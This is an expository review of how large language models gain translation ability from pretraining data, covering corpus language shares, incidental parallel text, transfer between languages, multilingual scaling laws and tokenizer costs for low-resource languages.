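mT0 scores higher than BLOOM in every direction on FLORES, but BLOOM scores higher in three of the four directions on WMT14, which is not known to be part of xP3. The two test sets differ in difficulty and in how BLEU splits the text, so the drop from 67.7 to 11.2 isn't all due to memorisation. But those differences apply to both models, so they can't explain why the order reverses.

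The FLORES results for mT0 should therefore be set aside. The other results still show a benefit from instruction tuning, though a narrower one. Truncating mT0's output barely changes its scores, so it stops where it should, and with no example in the prompt it beats raw BLOOM on WMT14 in all four directions. Most of that advantage disappears once BLOOM has an example and a rule for where to stop, but BLOOM is also 13 times larger, so mT0 did well for its size. The tuning may even have made outputs too short. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models tuned on xP3 tend to answer too briefly, because most of its tasks have short answers, and that forcing a minimum length raised the score on one translation task by 9 BLEU points.

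BLOOM's own FLORES scores are more trustworthy, because its training data is unlikely to include any of the test except the English sentences. Laurençon and colleagues don't list FLORES among the sources for ROOTS, and the large web crawl in that corpus dates from February 2021, a few months before FLORES-101 came out. Contamination is harder to rule out for Llama 2, because Meta released it two years after FLORES-101 and hasn't published its training text. However, Llama 2's best scores are plausible, and it would not have scored 0.25 on Sinhala if it had memorised that part of FLORES.

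## How translation ability comes from pretraining text

BLOOM and Llama 2 can translate although nobody trained them to. In pretraining they learned only to predict the next token. If a passage has *T* tokens and the model gives each token *x*ₜ a probability *p* based on the earlier ones, its error on the passage is

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training changes the weights in small steps that lower this error, over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

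Most pretraining passages are in one language and teach the model to write that language. A few contain a sentence together with its translation. For example, a clinic's web page might have "The clinic opens at nine" and, underneath, "La clinique ouvre à neuf heures". When the model has to predict *neuf*, the French words alone narrow the choice to the hours of the day, and the right hour might get a probability of 0.1. A model that also uses "nine" from the English sentence could give it 0.9, which cuts the error on that token from 2.3 to 0.1. Training strengthens the weights that connect the two words. A prompt that gives a sentence and then the name of another language resembles such a page, so the model translates by continuing it.

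On this account, a model needs enough ordinary text in each language to learn to read and write it, and something that links the two languages. It is less clear how much of that link has to come from translated passages and how much a model can work out from other clues, such as names, numbers and borrowed words that look the same in both languages.

### How much text each language gets

Laurençon and colleagues report that BLOOM's corpus, ROOTS, is 30.0% English, 16.2% Simplified Chinese, 12.9% French and 10.9% Spanish. Hindi makes up about 1.5%. All the African languages, excluding Arabic, together have 0.4 billion bytes, or less than 0.03% of the corpus. French has roughly 500 times as much.

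How the project collected its text explains part of this. A web crawl supplied 38% of ROOTS, but the project used it only for the 13 languages in which native speakers had set the cut-offs for its quality filters. None of the 13 was a sub-Saharan language such as Swahili or Yoruba, so all the text in those languages came from datasets and websites that participants collected. The filters also removed 49% of the crawl's Bengali documents, compared with 17% of the English ones.

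Llama 2's text is far more lopsided. Meta's language table, which *Getting More from Less* (2024) reproduces, lists 89.70% English, 0.17% German, 0.16% French, 0.15% Swedish, and 0.13% each for Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Another 8.38% is "unknown", some of it program code. The 26 languages other than English above the 0.005% cut-off share less than 2% of the text.

Shares can mislead, because the two models trained on very different amounts. BLOOM read roughly 350 billion tokens, and *Llama 2* (2023) gives 2 trillion for its models. Multiplying the shares by these totals gives rough amounts:

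| Language | BLOOM: share | BLOOM: tokens | Llama 2: share | Llama 2: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 105 billion | 89.70% | 1,790 billion |
| Chinese | 16.2% | 57 billion | 0.13% | 2.6 billion |
| French | 12.9% | 45 billion | 0.16% | 3.2 billion |
| Spanish | 10.9% | 38 billion | 0.13% | 2.6 billion |
| Arabic | 4.6% | 16 billion | below 0.005% | under 0.1 billion |
| German | not included | – | 0.17% | 3.4 billion |

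French's share of the pretraining text is 80 times smaller in Llama 2 than in BLOOM, but the amount of French is only 14 times smaller. Three billion tokens were evidently enough for Llama 2 to translate well into French, which was among its best target languages. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) points out that Arabic and Hebrew, by contrast, are missing from Llama 2's table, so each had fewer than about 100 million tokens.

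These amounts are approximate. The ROOTS shares count bytes, and an Arabic or Chinese character takes more bytes than a Latin letter. Meta's shares count documents, as *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) explains, so a language with short pages had fewer tokens than its share suggests. Documents also went into the "unknown" group when the language-identification program's confidence was too low, which probably happened more often in small languages.

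Newer corpora give languages other than English a larger share, but the order among those languages changes less. FineWeb-2, a large public web corpus, excludes English, which has its own corpus. *Apertus* (2025), the paper on a family of open-weight models from Switzerland, breaks FineWeb-2 down by number of documents. Russian has 13.3%, Mandarin 12.7%, German 9.4%, Spanish 8.9%, Japanese 8.2% and French 7.3%, together 60% of the total. Standard Arabic has 1.3%. The Apertus developers kept only the best 10% or 33% of the documents in 20 large languages and sampled the other languages at random, so their models were trained on a different mix of languages.

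German and French make up about 9% and 8% of the small non-English portion of Llama 2's training data, nearly the same shares as in FineWeb-2. Russian and Chinese have about half their FineWeb-2 shares. *MEXA* (2024), a study of how English-centred models handle other languages, suggests that developers sometimes deliberately include less text in non-Latin scripts, and gives Llama 2 as an example.

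Few developers publish how much of their training text is in each language. For Llama 3, Meta reported only that more than 5% of the text was non-English and that it covered over 30 languages, according to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the shares by having each model generate 100,000 random sequences and counting the languages in them. For Llama 2, the only model in the study with a published language table, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one (a rank correlation of 0.77 for the 7B version and 0.80 for the 13B). The method is useful for larger languages, but a language with 0.005% of the text would appear about five times in 100,000 sequences, so it reveals little about low-resource languages, where the estimates matter most.

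### Incidental translations in PaLM

Developers often don't deliberately add translations to pretraining text, but the web is full of them. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) counted the translations in the training text of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model whose weights were never openly released. That text contained 780 billion tokens, half of them from social media conversations. The study is old for this field, but few developers have allowed such a close look at their data since.

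The team split the text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each a whole document or part of one, and used a program to label the language of each word. They counted a piece as bilingual if it had a continuous stretch of English and one of another language. A second program then turned every sentence in the bilingual pieces into a vector and looked for pairs of sentences, one in each language, with similar vectors. This method found translations even when they were several paragraphs apart.

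About 1.4% of the pieces of text were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. The paper reports over 30 million pairs between English and 44 other languages, although its counts per language add up to about 28 million. Both totals are lower bounds because the search covered only pairs between English and those 44 languages.

The team read 100 of the English–French pieces to see what made them bilingual. Twenty percent contained translations. Another 20% had related text that wasn't a translation, such as a French quotation discussed in English. The rest were mainly unrelated texts on one page (24%), names and references in the original language (21%), and conversations that switched between languages (10%).

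The pairs are spread unevenly. French, German, Spanish and Italian have 20.2 million in total, while the 29 languages that the paper treats as low-resource share 1.2 million. French has 6.6 million, Hindi 121,000 and Burmese 7,000. Across the 44 languages, the number of pieces with translations correlates strongly (0.94) with the number of pieces in the language alone. A language with little text of its own therefore also has few translations, and a model trained on the web gets too little of both.

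To find out whether the translations matter, Briakou and colleagues trained new models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on a sample of the same text. Pieces with translations made up 0.5% of it. In a second run they replaced those pieces with other bilingual text, so that the total stayed the same. These are the BLEU scores into English on FLORES, with five examples in the prompt:

| Languages | 1B, all text | 1B, no translations | 8B, all text | 8B, no translations |
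|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 high-resource | 14.8 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 27.4 |
| 11 medium-resource | 5.7 | 2.1 | 21.4 | 18.7 |
| 29 low-resource | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 5.0 |

Removing half a percent of the text lowered the small model's score for translating from the high-resource languages by 40%, and the larger model's by 10%. The small model's low-resource scores hardly changed, but only because it could not translate those languages even before the removal.

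Briakou and colleagues conclude that incidental translations matter less as models grow. Removing them did lower BLEU by fewer points in the 8B model than in the 1B model, but the 8B model still lost about a quarter of its low-resource score. Scores this low are unreliable, so the comparison is suggestive at most. The 8B model was trained on no more text than the 1B model, which is too little for its size, and nobody has repeated the experiment at 540 billion parameters. The filters used to remove translations also missed some.

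An 8B model trained only on text labelled as English still scored 17.3 when translating from the four high-resource languages without being given any examples. It could do this only for languages written in the Latin alphabet, so it could not have helped speakers of Hindi or Burmese. Some French and Spanish text probably got through the filters, and the model may also have relied on words that resemble English ones.

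The pages with translations also affect how a model responds to a prompt. Many of them label the two versions, and the team collected these labels. English names such as "French:" appeared 1,207 times for the four high-resource languages but only 38 times for the 29 low-resource ones, for which labels in the language itself were more common. When the team prompted the full PaLM with those native names and no examples, its average score out of English rose from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF (the character part of ChrF++). This was mainly because PaLM answered in the right language 97% of the time, up from 69%. With five examples, the two prompts did equally well. Some of the apparent weakness in low-resource languages therefore came from a prompt format that was rare in the training text.

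### Seven ways to place the same translations

PaLM's translations came with the rest of its web text, so the team could remove them but had little control over their form. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) added translations deliberately and varied where they placed them in the training data. They trained models of 1.1 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 167 billion tokens. The base text was 82% English, 0.19% Indonesian and 0.12% Chinese. They replaced 4.5 billion tokens of it with 54 million Indonesian–English and 34 million Chinese–English sentence pairs.

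The table gives BLEU scores for each arrangement, first with no example in the prompt and then with five. It also includes BLOOM's smallest comparable version and a 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model for reference.

| Training text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added pairs | 2.5 / 2.6 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1.3 / 0.8 |
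| Only the Indonesian and Chinese halves, spread throughout | 2.4 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 9.8 | 0.8 / 1.7 | 3.7 / 4.3 |
| Both halves, each sentence next to a random English one | 2.0 / 3.3 | 14.7 / 13.9 | 1.0 / 3.8 | 4.5 / 2.7 |
| Adjacent pairs at the start | 7.4 / 25.4 | 5.6 / 21.0 | 9.6 / 18.6 | 2.7 / 7.1 |
| Adjacent pairs spread throughout | 22.0 / 31.8 | 27.5 / 33.7 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 7.4 / 12.5 |
| Adjacent pairs at the end | 35.9 / 41.5 | 35.4 / 39.1 | 9.6 / 32.6 | 10.7 / 15.2 |
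| Adjacent pairs at the end, a separate model for each direction | 44.2 / 44.3 | 41.9 / 41.6 | 28.5 / 33.3 | 16.1 / 16.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.1B | 2.2 / 21.9 | 18.4 / 27.3 | 2.3 / 18.1 | 4.6 / 10.7 |
| NLLB, 1.3B | 44.6 | 43.1 | 27.6 | 19.3 |

The cleanest comparison is between the third and fifth rows. Both models trained on the same sentences for the same length of time, and differed only in whether each sentence appeared next to its translation. Placing translations side by side raised the score for translating into Indonesian without examples from 2.0 to 22.0. We would expect this from the clinic page example, since a translation several documents away doesn't help a model guess the next word.

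The model trained on the sentences separately from their translations still scored 14.7 from Indonesian to English, against 1.5 for the model with no added text. Understanding a language well enough to give the gist in English seems to need less help than writing it, and BLOOM showed the same pattern with Swahili.

Text in a single language may still be able to teach translation. The Indonesian in the second row was about 1.2 billion tokens of detached sentences, which are poorer training material than whole documents. BLOOM had about 20 billion bytes of Indonesian, at least four times as much, and its small version scored 21.9 when translating into Indonesian once the prompt had five examples. BLOOM's developers split their sources by language, so they did not place translations side by side, but some bilingual text remained. Laurençon and colleagues mention Wiktionary entries that define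 foreign words and news stories with quotations in the original language. However, Qorib's fifth model beat BLOOM in all four directions with much less Indonesian and Chinese text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BLOOM, which also had more than 40 other languages to learn.

The scores without examples overstate the benefit of the added pairs for another reason. Qorib and colleagues put the name of the language in front of each sentence in the pairs, almost exactly as in their test prompt, so their models had been trained on the test format and BLOOM had not. The scores with five examples are a fairer measure, and they reduce the lead over BLOOM in translating into Indonesian from 20 points to 10.

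Timing mattered as much as placement. When the pairs came first, the model learned to translate, then lost the ability completely after the pairs ended. The scores in the fourth row come from the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), not the finished model. Web text supplies a few translations at a time throughout training, which avoids this loss but is less effective than concentrating them at the end.

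The separate models in the seventh row nearly match NLLB in three of the four directions and beat it when translating into Chinese, but each can translate only in the direction it was trained on. The model trained on English to Indonesian scored 44.2 in that direction and 0.07 in reverse, which is lower than the 1.5 of a model trained with no pairs at all. Giving it five examples did not help. It still handled English about as well as the model without pairs, with 48.8% accuracy on English common-sense questions against 50.4%. Qorib and colleagues compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer that B is A. Developers should therefore include every pair in both orders, which is easy to arrange.

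Qorib and colleagues ran each arrangement only once, because of the cost. Their significance tests show whether a difference would hold on other test sentences, but not whether it would hold if they trained the model again. The gap between 2 and 22 is too wide to be due to chance in a single run. Smaller gaps are less reliable, and the scores into Chinese without examples look especially unstable. After the team filtered out the worst pairs, that score rose from 9.6 to 24.2 in the sixth arrangement, while the score with five examples fell from 32.6 to 32.3.

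The filtering experiment also tested how many pairs a model needs. Cutting the Indonesian pairs from 54 million to 15.6 million barely changed the Indonesian scores. That is encouraging, but 15.6 million is still more than 15 times the ceiling for a low-resource language. The study tested no language with 100,000 or 10,000 pairs, and its results can't be scaled down proportionally.

### Copying first, translating later

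These experiments compare finished models, but Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) tracked translation ability during training in *Copy First, Translate Later*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 37 billion tokens, half of them English and the rest divided equally among German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese. They saved 200 copies of the model, one every 185 million tokens, and tested each on translating 100 common words in all 72 directions between the nine languages, given five examples.

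For the first several billion tokens of pretraining, the model mostly copied. It repeated a word from the examples or, a little later, the word it was supposed to translate. At the peak, 56% of its answers were copies. Copying gives the right answer when two languages share a word, such as *ala* ("wing") in Spanish and Italian, and the model got these words right first. Copying also led to errors when words only began alike. For example, the model translated German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken") into French as *irréparable*. By 9.5 billion tokens, it could choose the grammatical sentence from a pair more than 90% of the time in six of the languages, so it was learning the grammar of individual languages long before it could translate between them.

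At about 11 billion tokens, the model began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, and it copied less from then on. Such word pairs, which include nearly all those between Chinese and English, made up 77% of the test. Average accuracy at the end of training was 32%. EuroLLM, a European model of the same size that was trained on about 100 times as much text, scored 61% on the same test, so the run stopped long before the ability had fully developed.

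The model seems to have formed connections between languages before its answers showed them. Körner and colleagues replaced the middle layers of the finished model with those from earlier copies. With middle layers from halfway through training, at 18.8 billion tokens, the combined model reached 90% of the final accuracy. This fits a common view of multilingual models, in which the lower layers turn words of any language into a shared representation and the top layers turn that into words of the requested language.

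The model's training text contained some translations, although the team included none on purpose. A search found that between 0.24% and 1.61% of sentences had a match in the other language, depending on the pair, with the highest rates for pairs with English. The study can't establish how much of the shared representation came from these matches.

Simple counts also explain little about which words a model learns to translate first. Körner's team recorded how often each word, its translation, and the two together had occurred by the time the model first got the word right. The three counts accounted for only 8.7% of the variation in when the model learned a word. Qorib and colleagues found that their models translated a word correctly more often if it had appeared near its translation in the training text. The two results are compatible because Körner's team studied when a model learns a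 word, while Qorib and colleagues studied whether it does. Körner's test also uses only fairly common words, which narrows the range of counts.

The set-up implies that the model had read about 690 million tokens of each language other than English when it began to translate words without shared tokens. Llama 2's training data had fewer than 100 million tokens of any unlisted language, and BLOOM's had around 20 million of Yoruba. If a model needs hundreds of millions of tokens before a language connects to the others, these languages had far too few.

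The run doesn't establish that, however. All nine languages are large and had equal shares of the text, so the 11 billion tokens might reflect how much training the model needs to build a shared representation at all, rather than how much text it needs in each language. If so, the model might need far less text to add a small language to a representation it had already built from larger ones. The team acknowledges that the timing also depends on the words in the test, and translating single words is much easier than translating sentences.

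Researchers could test this directly by training the same model again with one of the nine languages cut to 100 million tokens, then 10 million, then 1 million, and recording when the model begins to translate that language's words, if it ever does. Körner and colleagues have published their code, test words and saved copies of the model, and their run took 281 hours on eight graphics processors, so a university laboratory could probably afford the test.

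## Transfer between languages and the limits of model size

A model may need much less text in a language if it has already learned a close relative. "The clinic opens at nine" is *A clínica abre ás nove* in Galician, and the Portuguese version differs by a single accent. Training on Portuguese adjusts the same weights used for Galician, so a model trained on plenty of Portuguese has already learned most of what it needs to translate that sentence. This cross-lingual transfer is one likely reason BLOOM could translate Galician and Llama 2 could translate Afrikaans.

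Sharing weights can also hurt performance, because training on one language can move the weights away from values that suited another. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which adding languages to a model of fixed size helps at first and then hurts performance in each of them. The developers of XLM-RoBERTa named this the curse of multilinguality in 2020.

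Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, measured how adding text in other languages helps or hurts a model's performance in a given language. They trained more than 10,000 very small models on 252 languages, giving each language between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of its own text and adding up to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages. They then estimated how much text in the language alone would have produced an equally good model. For languages with 1 million tokens, adding 100 million tokens from similar languages helped as much as having about 33% more text in the language itself, while the same amount from dissimilar languages helped as much as having 22% more. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion from other languages hurt the largest models as much as losing 63% of the language's own text, and the smallest as much as losing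 88%.

The gain for small languages is modest. It is equivalent to having a third more text, or 330,000 tokens, so it took about 300 tokens of related languages to replace one token of the language itself. But the largest of these models had only 45 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the smallest Llama 2.

### Which languages help which

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran a much larger study. It comprises 774 training runs on MADLAD-400, a web corpus of over 400 languages, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To find out whether a language *s* helps a language *t*, they trained one model on *t* alone for 42 billion tokens. They trained another on equal amounts of *s* and *t*, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same error on *t*:

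$$\text{score}(s\to t)=2-\frac{\text{tokens needed with both languages}}{\text{tokens needed with } t \text{ alone}}$$

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in *t*, the score is zero, which means *s* made no difference. A positive score means *s* helped, and a negative score means it interfered.

The resulting 38-by-38 matrix covers 1,444 language combinations. Closely related languages help one another, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay. In a 30-language version of the matrix, English is among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. This evidence that English is a central language is more direct than the Llama 2 correlations, which suggested otherwise. Help is often one-sided, though. Across all pairs, the help one language gives another is barely correlated with the help it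 receives in return (−0.11), but help in one direction does predict help in the other among relatives that share a script, such as Russian and Ukrainian.

Longpre and colleagues measured transfer directly only for pairs among ten large languages. For the rest, they continued training a multilingual model on one language at a time, recorded how its error changed in the others, and used a statistical model to turn these changes into scores. The estimates match the measured scores well (an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), but that check included no language smaller than Hindi. The matrix shows Urdu and Pashto interfering with every other language, and nobody has tested that result by training models on those pairs.

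### What predicts transfer

Most studies of language similarity use URIEL, the database behind the Llama 2 correlations. Besides the five distances that Diandaru and colleagues used, it offers an overall one based on structural features. For most of these distances, URIEL records each language as a list of ones and zeros that answer yes-or-no questions. The distance between two lists *u* and *v* depends on the angle between them. In its simplest form, the cosine distance, it is

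$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose each language is described by four features, marked 1 if true and 0 if false: the subject comes before the verb, the object comes before the verb, adjectives usually come before nouns, and the language has prepositions. English is then (1,0,1,1), French (1,0,0,1) and Japanese (1,1,1,0). The cosine distance is 0.18 between English and French, 0.33 between English and Japanese, and 0.59 between French and Japanese.

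The real lists are much longer and have many gaps. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (2024) explains that URIEL can fill a gap with a guess based on similar languages. *URIEL+* (2024), which tries to improve the database, reports that 31% of the languages with distances had no structural data, so their distances were based on default values. Languages with the least documentation also tend to have the least text, so URIEL is probably least reliable for low-resource languages.

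Researchers disagree about which kind of similarity matters most. Chang and colleagues found that similar syntax alone explained 24.2% of the variation in how well their models learned small languages, and adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. In ATLAS, a shared script mattered most. Pairs with the same script scored −0.23 on average, which means that a language needed about 12% more of its own text than it would have needed alone. Pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39, or about 20% more text. Sharing a language family also helped, but less.

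*Interference Matrix* (Alastruey, Janeiro et al., 2025) also found that script matters, but found no benefit from a shared language family. Tiny models were trained on every pair of 83 languages, with 1 million sentences each. Of the roughly 6,800 combinations, the only positive one was a slight gain for Bosnian from Croatian.

Differences in set-up may explain some of the disagreement. Chang and colleagues gave each test language its own tokenizer, while the other two teams used one tokenizer for all languages, which let languages in the same script share tokens. The amount of text also differs. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into Spanish and one other language. With only 118,000 Spanish sentence pairs, adding French helped Spanish more than adding Chinese did if the model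 was big enough. With 15.2 million pairs, the choice of second language made little difference. Similarity between languages therefore seems to matter mainly for those with little text.

Transfer can also occur between unrelated languages. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same amount of text, half of it Chinese. Almost all the rest was Spanish for one model and Japanese for the other. Neither language is related to Chinese, but the model trained with Japanese did much better on Chinese, which shares many written words with Japanese.

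Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, compared English and Russian as the main language in models for Slavic languages. The two worked equally well until the main language made up more than half of the training text, after which Russian was slightly better. A mixture of both gave the best results.

Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, found that the best predictor of transfer between languages in translation models is whether their training sets contain translations of the same sentences, rather than a property of the languages themselves. Languages that share such sentences develop more similar internal representations and help each other more.

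A language may have no relative that helps a model translate it. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a study based on work with Luxembourgish, argues that transfer is a by-product of shared weights and that developers rarely train for it directly. It also points out that many small languages lack what makes transfer work, such as similarity to a large language or a presence online.

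### Does grammar make a language harder to translate into?

Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested whether a language's structure affects translation quality once the amount of text is taken into account. They translated FLORES sentences from seven languages into 52 with NLLB-200 and with Tower+, a 9-billion-parameter language model that its developers trained further to translate 22 languages. They then added possible explanations for the ChrF++ scores one at a time. The table shows how much of the variation the explanations account for together at each step:

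| Factor added | NLLB-200 | Tower+ |
|---|---|---|
| Source language | 7% | 0% |
| Target is one of Tower+'s 22 languages | – | 45% |
| Amount of web text in the target language | 20% | 55% |
| Source and target share a script | 33% | 67% |
| Distance in the family tree | 34% | 67% |
| Variety of word forms in the target language | 36% | 69% |
| How often the target puts the main word of a phrase last | 40% | 71% |

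Text and script explain most of the explainable variation in scores. Word order adds a little, and both models score lower on languages that tend to put the main word of a phrase last, as Turkish and Japanese do with verbs. The analysis favours factors added earlier, because each later one can explain only the variation that remains.

The grammatical effects may partly come from the metric, because a model has more ways to differ from the reference translation in a language with many word forms. ChrF++ is a reasonable choice for small languages, but it leaves the size of the effect uncertain. Hirak and colleagues also had to estimate the amount of training text from a public web corpus.

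In the study, Tower+ beat NLLB-200, a dedicated translation system, on most of the 22 languages that Tower+ was trained to translate, but scored lower on every other target language. The extra training did not transfer well enough for Tower+ to compete on those other languages.

### A formula for the curse

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on evenly divided mixtures of 4 to 50 languages and fitted a formula to the error in each language:

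$$L=L_\infty+\frac{A\,K^{\varphi}}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens per language. *L*∞ is the error that remains however large the model and its training text become, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The middle term is the error from the model being too small, and the last is the error from too little text. If *K* is 1, the formula becomes a standard scaling law for one language.

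The fitted values are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so quadrupling the number of languages raises the middle term by about 16% and lowers the last term by about 5%. The middle term rises because the languages share a limited number of weights, and the last term falls because training on one language improves performance on others.

To add languages without making the existing ones worse, a developer has to keep *L* constant. With *r* times as many languages, a developer can do this with the least computing by multiplying the model size by *r*^(φ/α) and the total text by *r*^(1+ψ/β). For four times as many languages, the paper gives a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens in 8 languages (12.5 billion each) would need 2.8 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens (8.6 billion each) to cover 32 languages equally well.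 Each language needs 32% less text, but total computing rises by a factor of 3.8, almost as much as the number of languages.

The formula is least useful for low-resource languages because it assumes that every language can supply the same number of tokens and treats repeated text as if it were new. MADLAD-400 has only 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi and 0.77 billion of Swahili, so the 32-language model would have to train on the Swahili text about 11 times.

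This gets worse beyond 50 languages. If the same factors held up to 1,600 languages, the model would need to be only about 2.3 times larger and have 12 times as much text, with each language needing about 40% of what it needed at 50 languages. But Chang and colleagues gathered text in 1,572 languages from public sources and found at least 1.5 million tokens for only 252 of them, so the amount of text is the limit, whatever the size of the model.

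It is also unclear whether the formula holds for larger models. The biggest run had 8 billion parameters, a twentieth of BLOOM's size. Within the tested range, the penalty for adding languages shrank as models grew, so the formula's competition term may matter little at 100 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues fitted a rival formula to models of up to 1.46 billion parameters. It accurately predicted the error of 3.2-billion-parameter models, but those are only about twice as large.

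They also compared several methods of dividing training text among ten languages. Models with 243 million parameters had a total error of 24.1 with shares from the team's own formula, 24.4 with equal shares and 25.4 with shares based on ATLAS. The test comes from a competing team and uses small models, but it suggests that estimates of transfer aren't yet a dependable guide for dividing up training text. Both formulas predict error on ordinary text, and neither team measured translation.

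### Too little text or too little room?

Larger models will eventually fix poor translation of low-resource languages if the cause is that current models are too small, but they won't be enough if the cause is too little text. Experiments can help separate these explanations by changing either model size or the amount of text and holding the other constant.

Shaham and colleagues trained translation models of different sizes on data that included 15.2 million English–Spanish sentence pairs, about a fifth of the total. Training on other languages severely harmed Spanish translation in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters, did no harm at 176 million, and helped considerably at about 700 million. Whether the same amount of other text came from 1, 4 or 14 languages made little difference, so the harm came from too much other text for the size of the model.

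In translation into English, by contrast, only the smallest model lost quality. Competition between languages for model capacity therefore seems to affect writing a language more than understanding it. Alastruey and colleagues, in the paper on 1,600 languages, similarly report that current models can often understand poorly supported languages that they can't reliably write.

Foroutan and colleagues instead kept the model at 3 billion parameters and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. English had 40 billion tokens throughout, and its error was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. The other languages also stayed stable as long as they kept the same amount of text. Results got slightly worse only when the team boosted small languages by giving each language a share proportional to *D*^(1/3.3), where *D* is the amount of text it has, so a language with 1,000 times as much text as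 another gets only about 8 times the share. The team attributes this to the lower quality of the text in the boosted languages.

This is good evidence that the number of languages alone does little harm at this model size. But it's a weak test of the model's capacity, because without boosting, the last few hundred languages have so little text that they use hardly any of it. It's also better evidence about the languages that were already there than about how well the model learns the new ones.

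The clearest evidence about small languages comes from models trained on a single language. When Chang and colleagues trained such models on only 1 million tokens, larger models performed about as well as smaller ones. Larger models did gain more from other languages, since adding similar languages was equivalent to having 33% more text in the small language for the largest models and only 12% more for the smallest. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) likewise argues that small models miss out on transfer to low-resource languages.

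Both explanations are therefore partly right, but for different languages. Competition for model capacity mainly hurts languages with plenty of text, and mainly in models that are small for their training data. Languages with very little text do badly at any model size. BLOOM's failure at Yoruba fits this, since a model that large was hardly short of capacity. Low-quality text is a further problem. In *Interference Matrix*, low-resource languages were harmed more by sharing a model, and harmed other languages more, even though every language had the same number of sentences.

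These conclusions come mostly from small models, and only Shaham and colleagues measured translation. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) added languages to the training that follows pretraining in the newer open-weight models Qwen-3 and Gemma-3. This generally helped or did no harm, except in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and low-resource languages gained most. But the tasks were mathematics and calls to software functions, not translation. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied the effects of model size and language together.

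In ATLAS, continuing to train a 2-billion-parameter multilingual model on a single language beat training from scratch until the run reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Reaching even 144 billion tokens would mean repeating the Hindi text in MADLAD-400 about 18 times and the Swahili text almost 190 times. It therefore makes sense to build a model for a low-resource language from an existing multilingual model, even one that barely covers that language.

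## How tokenizers affect quality and cost

A developer who builds on an existing multilingual model also inherits its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Developers choose the tokenizer before pretraining, and it determines how many tokens the model needs to read or write a sentence in each language. Some languages require five or ten times as many tokens as English, which makes translation slower and more expensive and may also reduce its quality.

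### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. It then recounts and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, usually between 32,000 and 260,000 tokens. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) shows the first steps on the phrase "she shakes shoes". The letters *s* and *h* appear together three times, so "sh" becomes the first new token. The second merge joins "sh" to the space before it, and the third creates "es", which occurs in both "shakes" and "shoes".

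After many thousands of merges on web text, most common English words are single tokens. Khmer words rarely become single tokens, because the tokenizer merges a pair of Khmer letters only if it is more frequent than the next English, Chinese or Spanish candidate. Most tokenizers start from bytes rather than characters so that they can still encode Khmer. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two, and a Khmer, Tamil or Amharic letter three. When a character has no token of its own, the tokenizer encodes it as bytes.

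*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes an extreme case. Tekken, a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens from the French company Mistral, has none in the script of Odia, an Indian language with more than 30 million speakers. Another vocabulary of the same size has 725 Odia tokens, so size does not explain their absence from Tekken.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured how often three recent open-weight models fall back to bytes on web text. The table gives the share of all tokens that are fragments of a character:

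| Language | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.003% | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| Hindi | 0.1% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Sinhala | 4.5% | 45.0% | 93.0% |
| Burmese | 6.4% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Khmer | 12.2% | 50.3% | 96.0% |
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

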